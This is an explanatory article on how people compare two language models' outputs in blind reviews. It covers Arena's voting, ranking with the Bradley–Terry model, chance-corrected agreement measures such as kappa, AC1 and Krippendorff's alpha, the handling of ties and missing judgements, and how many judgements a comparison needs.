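# Human evaluation protocols for comparing model outputs: reviewer agreement and incomplete review

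## How a blind comparison of two model responses is organised

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can write a letter, a summary or a piece of advice in many acceptable ways, and there is no answer key to mark the result against. Researchers therefore often ask people to judge which of two models does better. They give both models the same prompt, show someone the two responses side by side without saying which model wrote which, and ask that person to pick the better one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of such comparisons on language models to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that directly preceded ChatGPT.

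A pair is one prompt and its two responses. A judgement is one reviewer's verdict on one pair, which can be that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. The comparison is blind when the organisers do not tell the reviewer which source produced which response, though the reviewer can still guess.

Much of the data on such comparisons comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that began as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote, and Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

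### Choosing the prompts and producing the responses

The results of a comparison apply only to the kinds of prompts used, so the organisers first decide what the prompts should represent. If they have a large bank of prompts, they can sample from it at random. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models act on the values they profess, drew 60 scenarios from a set of 500 for its human check. Each scenario had the same chance of selection, and the random seed was published so that others could redraw the same sample. A random sample of that size can include very few prompts on some topics, which quotas prevent. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses a stratified sample of 30 pairs, in which each model and each genre appears five times.

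Visitors to Arena type whatever prompts they like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, defends this as a way to collect fresh, varied prompts that resemble real use. The drawback is that nobody knows what population those prompts represent beyond the people who happen to visit.

Each model then answers every prompt. Zhang and Su (2026) describe an unusually complete protocol in *DramaGrow*, a study of machine-written Chinese serial drama. They gave four models the same story specifications, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is), and they switched off step-by-step reasoning for all four. If settings differ, their effects can be mistaken for differences between models. Identical settings are not always the fairest choice, though, because some models perform best with reasoning on.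 The organisers have to decide whether to compare models under equal conditions or with the settings their users would normally have.

A model generates its responses partly at random, so it would produce a different response on a second attempt. A single pair compares only two responses, so reviewers need many pairs to learn about the two models.

### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

A blind comparison requires removing the model's name from file names, metadata and the text itself, as well as from the top of the page. For *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which tested systems that write literature surveys, the organisers removed the names of the methods from the complete PDFs, relabelled the manuscripts A, B and C, and kept the key separately. The experts saw neither the key nor any automatic scores until they had submitted their verdicts. The organisers also changed the key from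 topic to topic. If A had always meant the same system, an expert who liked the first few A manuscripts might have begun to expect good work under that letter.

Visitors to Arena can ask a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues afterwards used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or company by name. The site reveals both names straight after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes cast once the names are known do not count towards the ranking. Style is harder to deal with. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) scrubbed the file names but did not change the writing, and they acknowledged that stylistic habits may have revealed some models' identities.

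For each pair, software then randomly chooses which response appears on the left. Some reviewers may favour whichever response they read first. If one model were always on the left, this bias would look like a preference for that model. Random order spreads the effect of the bias over both models, so it roughly cancels over many pairs, even though the bias itself remains. In a study of 30 pairs, chance may still put one model on the left 20 times. To prevent this, the organiser can put each model on the left 15 times and randomise only which pairs those are.

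### Assigning reviewers and asking the question

The number of reviewers per pair varies widely. Zhang and Su had the same five reviewers judge every pair, 96 in a first round and 135 in a second, for 1,155 judgements in all. In *ActReview* (2026), a study of machine-written peer review, two reviewers judged each of 200 comparisons. The creative-writing study used one reviewer per pair, which requires the fewest judgements, but there is no way to tell whether a second reviewer would have agreed. Arena pairs also normally receive one vote each, because visitors write their own prompts and a pair is normally seen by only one visitor.

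Arena hosts several hundred models, so its software must also choose which two to compare. Its policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives public models a mostly equal chance of selection, with extra weight for new and leading ones. Chiang and colleagues had earlier steered votes towards closely matched models, which take more votes to tell apart. Uneven selection would distort a plain average of wins, because a model compared mostly with weak opponents would look strong. Arena corrects for this by reweighting the votes when it computes scores.

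The question determines what reviewers judge. Reviewers in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* answered "Which demonstrates the stated values better?", so a response could win while being dull or badly written. Some organisers ask several questions about the same pair. Reviewers in the creative-writing study judged obedience to the instructions separately from overall quality, and those in *ActReview* judged technical accuracy, depth and an overall verdict, among other things. Zhang and Su asked reviewers for a preference, a degree of confidence, a main reason and a quoted passage as evidence. Their first round of 480 judgements took reviewers about 40 hours, or five minutes per judgement.

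Protocols also differ in the answers they permit. In a forced choice, the reviewer must name a winner, so every judgement counts for one model or the other. But a reviewer who sees no difference has to guess, and something irrelevant, such as reading order, may influence the guess. A tie option removes the need to guess, but hurried reviewers can use it to avoid deciding. The instructions in *Deep Academic Survey* allowed experts to declare a tie when they found no meaningful difference in overall quality, but not just because both manuscripts were acceptable. The creative-writing study used five options, from "A clearly better" through a tie to "B clearly better", which also record how strong a preference is.

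A single tie button can mean that the two responses are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to choose. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons Arena gives its visitors: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Zhang and Su offered a "hard to distinguish" option. A "cannot tell" option also seems worth having for reviewers who don't know enough to judge, since that answer is closer to a missing judgement than to a tie.

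Ties made up 30–40% of the votes in the three Arena datasets that Tang and colleagues examined. To test the usual assumption that a tie shows two models to be equally able, the researchers had a language model score 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. A difficulty score of 0 went with a 37% higher risk of a tie, and a subjectivity score of 0 with a 35% higher risk, while closeness between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Two models that both get an easy sum right will tie even if one is much better at hard problems. This can explain only some of the ties, because prompts in the middle of either scale showed no clear pattern.

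### From verdicts to a win rate

The table below shows the results of an invented study of two models, X and Y, after the organisers used the key to replace "left" and "right" with the models' names. They planned to have three reviewers judge six pairs. Empty cells are missing judgements.

| Pair | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | Y | |
| 3 | tie | X | |
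| 4 | Y | | Y |
| 5 | | Y | |
| 6 | | | |

The organisers have ten of the 18 planned judgements, with five for X, four for Y and one tie. A model's win rate is the share of judgements in its favour, and it depends on how ties are counted. Without the tie, X wins 5 of 9, or 56%. With the tie as half a win, X has 5.5 of 10, or 55%. Reporting "wins or ties" gives 60%. One tie makes little difference, but with 40 wins for X, 25 losses and 35 ties, the same three calculations would give 62%, 58% and 75%. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* leaves ties out and reports their share separately, whereas *ActReview* counts each as half a win. Either method is defensible as long as the reader knows which was used.

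Pairs 1 to 4 form the overlap set, the pairs that at least two reviewers judged. Only these pairs can be used to measure agreement between reviewers. Pair 5 counts only towards the win rate, and pair 6 counts towards neither measure.

The empty cells also change how much each pair counts. Pair 1 supplies three of the ten judgements, all for X, while pair 5 supplies one. *ActReview* first averaged the verdicts within each pair and then averaged over pairs, so that every pair counted equally. Applied to the table, this method gives X a score of 45%, so the same ten verdicts now favour Y. If the table had no gaps, the two ways of averaging would give the same score.

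Other organisers decide each pair by a vote before totalling the results. *Deep Academic Survey* used the verdict chosen by at least two experts, and all 72 comparisons produced one. Zhang and Su required four votes out of five. In their second round, 114 of the 135 pairs met that standard, and they kept the other 21 separate as disputed. The reason for this threshold is that removing any one or two of the five reviewers cannot reverse a 4–1 vote, whereas three of the ten possible three-person panels would reverse a 3–2 vote. This keeps the verdict from depending on one reviewer's presence, though five other people might still have voted differently. It also selects the clearer cases, so a result for the 114 pairs does not describe all 135.

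A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured win rate, computed by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If 56 of 100 independent judgements favour X, the interval runs from about 46% to 66%. This range includes 50%, so we cannot tell from this result which model people prefer.

### Scoring one response at a time

Reviewers could instead score each response separately. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants compared ten models' answers to 62 questions with expert-checked reference answers and scored them from 1 to 5. They first practised on five questions with pre-scored examples and discussed the scores as a group, so that a 4 would mean roughly the same to everyone. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for Arena because it is hard to set a common scoring standard for a large crowd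 of strangers.

Scoring ten models separately takes ten scores per question, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Low scores for both responses also show a weakness that a pairwise win would hide. But scores can miss small differences, as Zhang and Su found with a language model as the judge. The model agreed with the human panel on 85% of pairs when it compared two scripts directly, but on only 54–56% when it scored each script separately and near-equal scores counted as ties. When every difference in score counted, agreement rose to about 72% for two of the three scoring methods. The experiment did not test whether people gain as much from seeing both scripts together.

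### Ranking many models with the Bradley–Terry model

For two models a win rate is enough. When there are dozens, and each has met only some of the others, the organisers need to place them all on one scale. The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor *i* a single number, its strength *s*, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

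$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. Suppose that B beats C in three quarters of their decisive judgements, and A beats B in two thirds. Only differences in strength matter, so C's strength can be set to 0. B's strength is then 1.10, and A's is 0.69 higher, at 1.79. The formula predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if the two were never compared directly. Real results rarely fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

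Rating systems often convert these numbers to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. On the Elo scale, a seven-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%.

Strengths have confidence intervals too. In one snapshot of Arena's leaderboard, the top four scores were 1526 ± 10, 1522 ± 5, 1511 ± 6 and 1507 ± 6. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst places each model could hold. The leader's interval overlaps the second model's and, by one point, the third's, but not the fourth's, so the leader could rank anywhere from first to third.

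The formula does not account for ties. According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counted a tie as both a win and a loss, which moves the two models' ratings closer together. When they ignored ties in updating the ratings, four rating systems predicted later votes better, by 0.5–3% in relative terms. In a snapshot of the leaderboard without ties, Arena's top score was 1550 instead of 1526, based on 3,309 votes instead of 4,273, and the gap between first and fourth place was 24 points instead of 19.

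Giving each model a single strength also assumes that preferences don't form circles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These can arise when models excel at different things. *Deep Academic Survey* looked for circles in the experts' majority verdicts and found none. Chiang and colleagues compute their intervals by a method that remains sound in large samples even where the formula is only an approximation, but a ranking still hides any differences between kinds of prompt.

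### Why people still do the judging

For open-ended writing, organisers usually want to measure what people prefer. A model judge, meaning a language model that gives the verdicts in place of a reviewer, can only predict this, although it costs very little and doesn't tire. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that researchers still treat human evaluation as the standard for long texts, where automatic measures work poorly, and that human verdicts are now also used to check model judges. The check is necessary because a model judge may be good at one question and worse at another. In the creative-writing study, the model judge agreed with the human reviewers more on whether a text had followed its instructions than on whether it was good, although 30 pairs with one reviewer each can give only a rough indication.

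The strongest case for replacing people comes from Arena's AutoEval, a model trained on millions of visitors' votes. Arena tested it on models released after April 2026, when its training data ended. Its ranking correlated with that of the live votes at above 0.98, and it picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart. It also takes less than an hour, while collecting votes takes days. But AutoEval depends on human votes for its training, and it predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models used as judges. Arena labels the AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough human votes have come in. Users' views of what makes a good response keep changing, so old votes gradually become less useful.

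Human comparison of specialised work is slow. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended expert reviewers over the automated grader they had built.

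## Measuring agreement between reviewers

A win rate does not show how much the reviewers disagreed. Model X can win 60% of judgements because everyone prefers it on the same 60% of pairs, or because every verdict is close to a coin toss. Organisers can tell these cases apart only by using the pairs that at least two people judged, called the overlap set.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict on the same pair of outputs. When there are more than two reviewers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a pair of outputs as agreed only if every reviewer gave the same verdict. Most of the standard statistics are instead based on the share of matching verdicts across every combination of two reviewers. Five reviewers make ten combinations. Six of the ten match in a 4–1 vote, which is 60% agreement, and four match in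 a 3–2 vote, which is 40%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both votes count as zero.

Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because some of it would occur by chance. Two reviewers choosing at random agree on half of all pairs when there are two equally likely verdicts, and on a third when there are three. Mei and colleagues trained readers to record what published papers disclose about their human evaluations. The readers matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions but 69% of multiple-choice questions. After correction for chance, agreement was almost the same for the two kinds of question, at 0.51 and 0.52.

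### Correcting for chance

Most chance-corrected measures have the same form:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The measures differ in how they estimate $A_e$, which affects the result more than one might expect.

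The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known version, Cohen's kappa, in 1960. It applies to two reviewers and bases chance on how often each of them used each verdict:

$$A_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

where $p_{1c}$ is the share of the first reviewer's verdicts that fall in category $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the second reviewer's share. Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001, uses a different estimate:

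$$A_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_c \bar p_c\,(1-\bar p_c)$$

where $q$ is the number of possible verdicts and $\bar p_c$ is the average of the two reviewers' shares.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 pairs of responses from models A and B, with no ties allowed. The table shows two possible outcomes, both with 80% raw agreement.

| | Balanced verdicts | Lopsided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 40 | 80 |
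| Both choose B | 40 | 0 |
| Only reviewer 1 chooses A | 10 | 10 |
| Only reviewer 2 chooses A | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 50% | 18% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the balanced case, each reviewer chooses A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the lopsided case, each reviewer chooses A 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is higher than the observed agreement of 0.80, so kappa is negative, at (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11.

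The value is negative despite 80% agreement because the reviewers never judged B better on the same pair. Each judged B better on ten pairs, and two people choosing their ten at random would have shared one on average. The verdicts therefore give no reason to think that the reviewers can identify the prompts on which B does well, even though both prefer A overall.

Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), in which two people rated models built for satellite and map data, contains an extreme case. On one attribute, the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. The formula gives zero whenever one rater gives every model the same score, however often the other rater agrees. On another attribute, the raters agreed on all 14 models, and the paper again reports a kappa of 0.00. However,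 if every score is identical, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Kappa is also unstable when one verdict dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that chance agreement is then close to observed agreement, and small changes in either can greatly change kappa. If two of the 80 pairs in the lopsided case moved from "both choose A" to "both choose B", raw agreement would stay at 80% but kappa would rise from −0.11 to 0.05. The same change in the balanced case would leave kappa at 0.60.

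AC1 avoids the paradox because its formula in effect treats lopsided verdicts as a sign that most pairs were easy and that reviewers seldom had to guess. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is useful in small studies. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because it uses a different model of chance and so measures something else. In the example, two reviewers who ignored the responses and each picked A at random with 90% probability would agree on about 82 pairs and have an AC1 of 0.78. A high AC1 on lopsided verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers read the responses. A third option is to fix chance agreement at one half, which gives 0.60 in both cases.

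### Coding verdicts by model or by position

The organisers could record each verdict as "left" or "right", according to where the preferred response appeared on the screen, instead of as "A" or "B". Suppose both reviewers saw the same order, and A was on the left in half of the pairs for each combination of verdicts. The 80 pairs on which both chose A then become 40 on which both chose left and 40 on which both chose right, and the 20 disagreements still divide ten and ten. These are the same numbers as in the balanced case, so kappa returns to 0.60, even though the reviewers preferred the same responses as before. If the order were random, kappa would be close to 0.60.

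Coding by model treats the reviewers' shared preference for A as chance agreement and removes it, so kappa measures whether they agree on the exceptions. Coding by position keeps that preference in. Position coding seems more relevant to the claim that people prefer A, because the shared preference is the finding itself. For a claim about which kinds of prompt suit B, the relevant figure is the −0.11 from model coding. If a study reports kappa without saying how it coded the verdicts, readers can't tell which kind of agreement it measured.

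Coding verdicts by position adds little to raw agreement. With two verdicts and a balanced order, chance agreement is one half, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. However, position coding does catch one fault that model coding can miss. If two reviewers always click on the left-hand response and see the same random order, they agree on every pair, and half of their verdicts go to each model. Their kappa is 1 when verdicts are coded by model, but it cannot be calculated when they are coded by position, because every verdict is "left".

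Organisers usually shuffle the order separately for each reviewer, so that two people who always click left will agree only half the time. They then can't use screen position to measure agreement, because two people who prefer the same response may see it on opposite sides. Instead, they can randomly label the two responses in each pair "first" and "second", keep those labels the same for all reviewers, and convert each verdict to these labels. In the lopsided case, this again gives about 0.60.

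When a study compares more than two models, coding each verdict by the preferred model's name can also overstate chance-corrected agreement. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had people compare 120 pairs drawn from six models' answers, with the order shuffled separately for each reviewer. They coded each verdict as the preferred model's name or a tie, and five reviewers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47. But each reviewer was choosing between two models, not six. Reviewers tied on 23% of items, so if the models won about equally often, coding by name puts chance agreement at roughly 15%. Two people choosing at random between the two responses on the screen, at the same tie rate, would agree about 35% of the time. The paper also reports agreement of 0.56 among the five reviewers, apparently the raw rate. Correcting this for 15%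 chance agreement gives 0.48, close to the published value, while correcting for 35% gives about 0.32. Casu and colleagues also scored each reviewer against the other four with a measure that codes verdicts as A, B or tie, and the average was 0.34. The lower figures probably describe the reviewers' agreement more fairly.

### More reviewers and empty cells

Joseph Fleiss extended chance correction to larger panels in 1971. Fleiss' kappa uses the average agreement over all combinations of two reviewers. If $m$ reviewers judge a pair and $m_c$ of them choose verdict $c$, agreement on that pair is

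$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_c m_c\,(m_c-1)$$

which gives the 60% for a 4–1 vote. $A_o$ is the average of this over all pairs. For $A_e$, Fleiss pooled everyone's verdicts, worked out the overall share of each category, and added up the squares of those shares. The formula requires the same number of verdicts on every pair, so one absent reviewer is enough to break it.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, does not have this limit. It starts from disagreement:

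$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The numerator, $D_o$, measures how much verdicts on the same pair differ. The denominator, $D_e$, is how much they would differ if verdicts were unrelated to the pairs. The calculation compares each verdict with the others on its pair and gives it the same total weight however many others there are.

The invented study of models X and Y, which has ten of its 18 planned verdicts, illustrates the calculation. Pair 5 has only one verdict, so it is excluded because there is no other verdict to compare it with. The remaining nine are five for X, three for Y and one tie. Reviewers agree on pair 1 (three verdicts for X) and pair 4 (two for Y). They disagree on pair 2 (X and Y) and pair 3 (a tie and X), which together contain four of the nine verdicts, so $D_o$ is 4/9, or 0.44. There are 36 ways to draw two of the nine verdicts, and the two differ in 23 of them,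 so $D_e$ is 23/36, or 0.64. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, or 0.30.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a larger example with four observers and 12 items. Seven of the 48 cells are empty, and one value is excluded because no other observer rated that item. The remaining 40 values give an alpha of 0.743. The calculation does not require guessing the missing verdicts, but the result describes only the existing ones. Agreement on the missing verdicts could have been better or worse.

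Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that researchers should use alpha instead of kappa even when no data are missing. Their main objection is that Cohen's formula includes each reviewer's personal habits in the baseline. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements in the balanced case, reviewer 1 chose A and reviewer 2 chose B. This systematic difference is a worse problem than scattered slips, yet kappa would rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, while alpha would stay at 0.60. The example also shows that the two measures can differ for two reviewers with complete data, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes them as equivalent. Their values are usually close. The kappa paradox also affects alpha, which is likewise −0.11 in the lopsided case.

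An alpha of 0.30 from only nine verdicts means very little, and any alpha needs a confidence interval. Hayes and Krippendorff calculate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the study's own data and recalculating alpha each time. In their example, five observers rated how competitive each of 40 newspaper articles made a political candidate appear, supplying 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

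### Where a tie belongs

The calculation for models X and Y treated a tie as a third category, as far from X as Y is. That seems too strict, because a tie is closer to a win for X than a win for Y is. Alpha can account for this if each verdict is given a number and differences are squared. If a win for X is 1, a tie ½ and a win for Y 0, then X against Y counts as a full disagreement and a tie against either counts as a quarter. $D_o$ falls to 0.28 and $D_e$ to 0.47, and alpha rises from 0.30 to 0.41. Leaving out the tie would give 0.50, but it would also exclude the X verdict paired with it.

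All three values come from the same few verdicts. The choice of measure matters in real studies because ties often cause much of the disagreement. In the work by Casu and colleagues, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one output. Their measure gave such cases half credit, whereas squared differences would give three quarters. Krippendorff's ordinal alpha gives no fixed credit, because the distance between two verdicts depends on how often reviewers used those verdicts and any between them. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff found an ordinal alpha of 0.76, but only 0.48 when they ignored the order of the four ratings. Artstein and Poesio favour such weighted measures for many language tasks in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, but concede that they make the resulting value even harder to interpret.

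Readers can sometimes infer part of how alpha was calculated from the reported figures. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) reports that two people judged 350 pairs and agreed on 70.6% of them, with an alpha of 0.60. If the only verdicts were a win for either side or a tie, and every mismatch counted as a full disagreement, alpha could not exceed 0.56 at 70.6% agreement. The calculation must therefore have given partial credit for near misses or used more categories, but the two figures alone cannot show which.

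On scales with more than three answers, merging adjacent steps, such as "A clearly better" and "A slightly better", tends to raise kappa, because most disagreements are between neighbouring steps. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* notes that merging tends to lower kappa when mistakes are equally likely to land in any category. "Both are bad" can reasonably count as a tie if the aim is to measure agreement on preference, but "Cannot tell" belongs with the empty cells.

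### The origin of the usual thresholds

Researchers commonly look up whether a coefficient is good enough, and many use the bands for kappa from Landis and Koch (1977). *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* labels values below 0 as poor, 0 to 0.2 as slight, 0.2 to 0.4 as fair, 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial, and above 0.8 as almost perfect.

Landis and Koch chose these bands to keep their wording consistent in a single example, without deriving them from data or theory. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis and agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. Later writers dropped the qualification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*,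 for instance, calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter and were meant for practical use in content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories and researchers treat the results as data. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-analysis software, summarises his 2019 advice as rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, treating 0.800 or more as reliable. It adds that the cut-off depends on how much is at stake in the conclusions. Chance variation also makes it uncertain whether data meet a cut-off. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. Those ratings would fail the 0.800 cut-off but comfortably pass the 0.667 one.

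The labels also depend on the coefficient and on how the verdicts are coded. Agreement on the lopsided verdicts for models A and B is poor by kappa (−0.11), moderate by kappa when the verdicts are coded by position (0.60), and substantial by AC1 (0.76).

Preferences pose a deeper difficulty because people may differ without anyone being wrong. If the same share $p$ of the public prefers the more popular response in every pair, and two people picked at random judge each pair by their honest tastes, their expected agreement follows from $p$. With the verdicts coded by position, kappa is $(2p-1)^2$.

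| Share who prefer the more popular response | Two people agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 63% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.81 |

For kappa to reach 0.80, about 95% of people would have to favour the same response in every pair. A three-to-one majority, which most developers would consider decisive, produces a kappa of 0.25, or "fair". A study with that kappa can still measure the win rate accurately if it collects more judgements to average out the differences between reviewers, so a fixed cut-off for kappa seems a poor test of whether a win rate is trustworthy.

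It makes more sense when someone will rely on the verdict for each pair, for example to check a model judge against human answers, or when the question has a right answer, such as whether a response kept to its word limit. For subjective tasks, James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks drawn from replication. Organisers would compare their reviewers' agreement with that of a second, similar panel on the same task, which at least ties the standard to how much agreement the task allows.

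### Consistency and correctness

Agreement between reviewers is easy to confuse with stability and accuracy. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes stability (whether one person gives the same answer when repeating the task), replicability (whether different people working independently give the same answer) and accuracy (whether the answers match a trusted standard). He ranks evidence of replicability above evidence of stability and below evidence of accuracy. Preferences seldom have a trusted standard, so replicability is usually the strongest of the three that organisers can test.

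A judge can give consistent verdicts and still agree poorly with people. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent, whatever the quality of the responses. Casu and colleagues had six model judges repeat their verdicts. The judges gave the same answer 81–97% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.21 to 0.32.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. They may all prefer a response that contains a confident falsehood if none of them knows it is false. James notes that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing reviewers towards superficial judgements. A panel of experts with the same background may agree because they share blind spots.

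### Error or difference of opinion

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreement between reviewers. Some treat it mainly as a fault in the measurement. They think reviewers diverge because they misread the instructions, apply different criteria or lose concentration, so organisers should write clearer guidelines, train the reviewers and perhaps remove those who still disagree with the others. Mei and colleagues trained their reviewers for three weeks, with two rounds of practice papers and individual discussions of every disagreement, until they reached 73% agreement. Casu and colleagues excluded one of six reviewers, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five.

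The other view is that much disagreement reflects real differences between people, and researchers lose information by removing it. James draws here on *When the Majority Is Wrong*, a 2023 paper by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein about subjective tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive. If the remark targets a small group and few reviewers belong to it, the majority can outvote the people best placed to judge it. Fleisig and colleagues favour modelling individual reviewers over combining their answers into one. Fleisig and co-authors call for more detailed reporting of disagreements in later work, which Mei and colleagues cite as a reason for their own checklist.

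The same loss can occur in comparisons of models. Suppose 60% of users like brief answers, 40% like detailed ones, and model A always gives the shorter answer. A wins 60% of individual votes. If a large panel decides each pair by majority vote, A wins nearly every pair, and a developer would not learn from the result that 40% of users prefer the other model.

Those who regard disagreement as error can reply that it doesn't always reflect diversity of opinion. A tired reviewer clicking at random also lowers agreement, and reporting that person's verdicts as a minority perspective would be misleading. A spread of verdicts is also hard to interpret if some reviewers judged accuracy and others judged style, so reviewers need common instructions before their differences of opinion can be measured.

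Others object that training can create agreement artificially. If organisers coach reviewers until they all favour concise answers, the win rate reflects the organisers' taste and no longer predicts what users will prefer. Krippendorff, though firmly committed to reliable data, similarly warns that undocumented training and settling doubts by consensus produce deceptively high agreement, which no longer shows that other people could reproduce the results from the written instructions. Excluding an unusual reviewer also makes the win rate a worse predictor of users' preferences if that reviewer represents a sizeable minority of them. Casu and colleagues partly guarded against this by repeating an analysis with all six reviewers and with a majority label. The top model judge stayed first each time, but the middle of the ranking changed.

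Each position is sound for some questions. Mei's readers were mostly recording facts, such as whether a paper stated how much it paid its reviewers, so it was reasonable to train them towards the same answer. When reviewers judge which of two poems is better, organisers can still train them to use the form and to read both responses to the end, but have little basis for correcting their verdict.

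Researchers can also estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by showing reviewers some of the same pairs again after they have had time to forget them. If people had no lasting tastes, they would match their own earlier verdicts only about as often as they match someone else's. Suppose reviewers agree with each other on 70% of pairs. If they repeat their own verdicts 72% of the time, nearly all the disagreement is inconsistency, and clearer instructions or easier working conditions might reduce it. If they repeat them 95% of the time, most of it is a stable difference between people, and further training would only hide it.

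## How many judgements are enough, and when a review counts as complete

The number of judgements needed to tell two models apart depends mainly on how close they are. If people prefer one model nine times in ten, about 20 judgements will usually reveal it, but detecting a 52% win rate takes thousands.

### The budget formula

Suppose the organisers collect $n$ independent judgements, excluding ties, and each favours model X with probability $p$. The preference margin $\delta$ is $p - \tfrac12$. The observed win rate will differ from $p$ by chance, and the typical size of that difference, the standard error, is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ when $p$ is near one half.

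If the models are equally good, the organisers want at most a 5% chance of declaring a winner, so they declare one only when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If X really is better, they want a good chance of detecting it, and 90% is a common choice, which statisticians call 90% power. An observed win rate has a 90% chance of being no more than 1.28 standard errors below the true one, so the true rate must lie 1.28 standard errors past the cut-off. The margin therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors:

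$$\delta = \frac{1.96 + 1.28}{2\sqrt n} \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a 56% win rate as an example. The margin over 50% is 0.06, so the formula gives 2.63 / 0.0036, or about 731 judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether model judges favour their own medical answers, separately calculates that a 65% win rate with the same two risks requires about 114 observations, close to the formula's 117.

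| True win rate | Margin | Judgements for 90% power | Judgements for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 784 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 544 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 |
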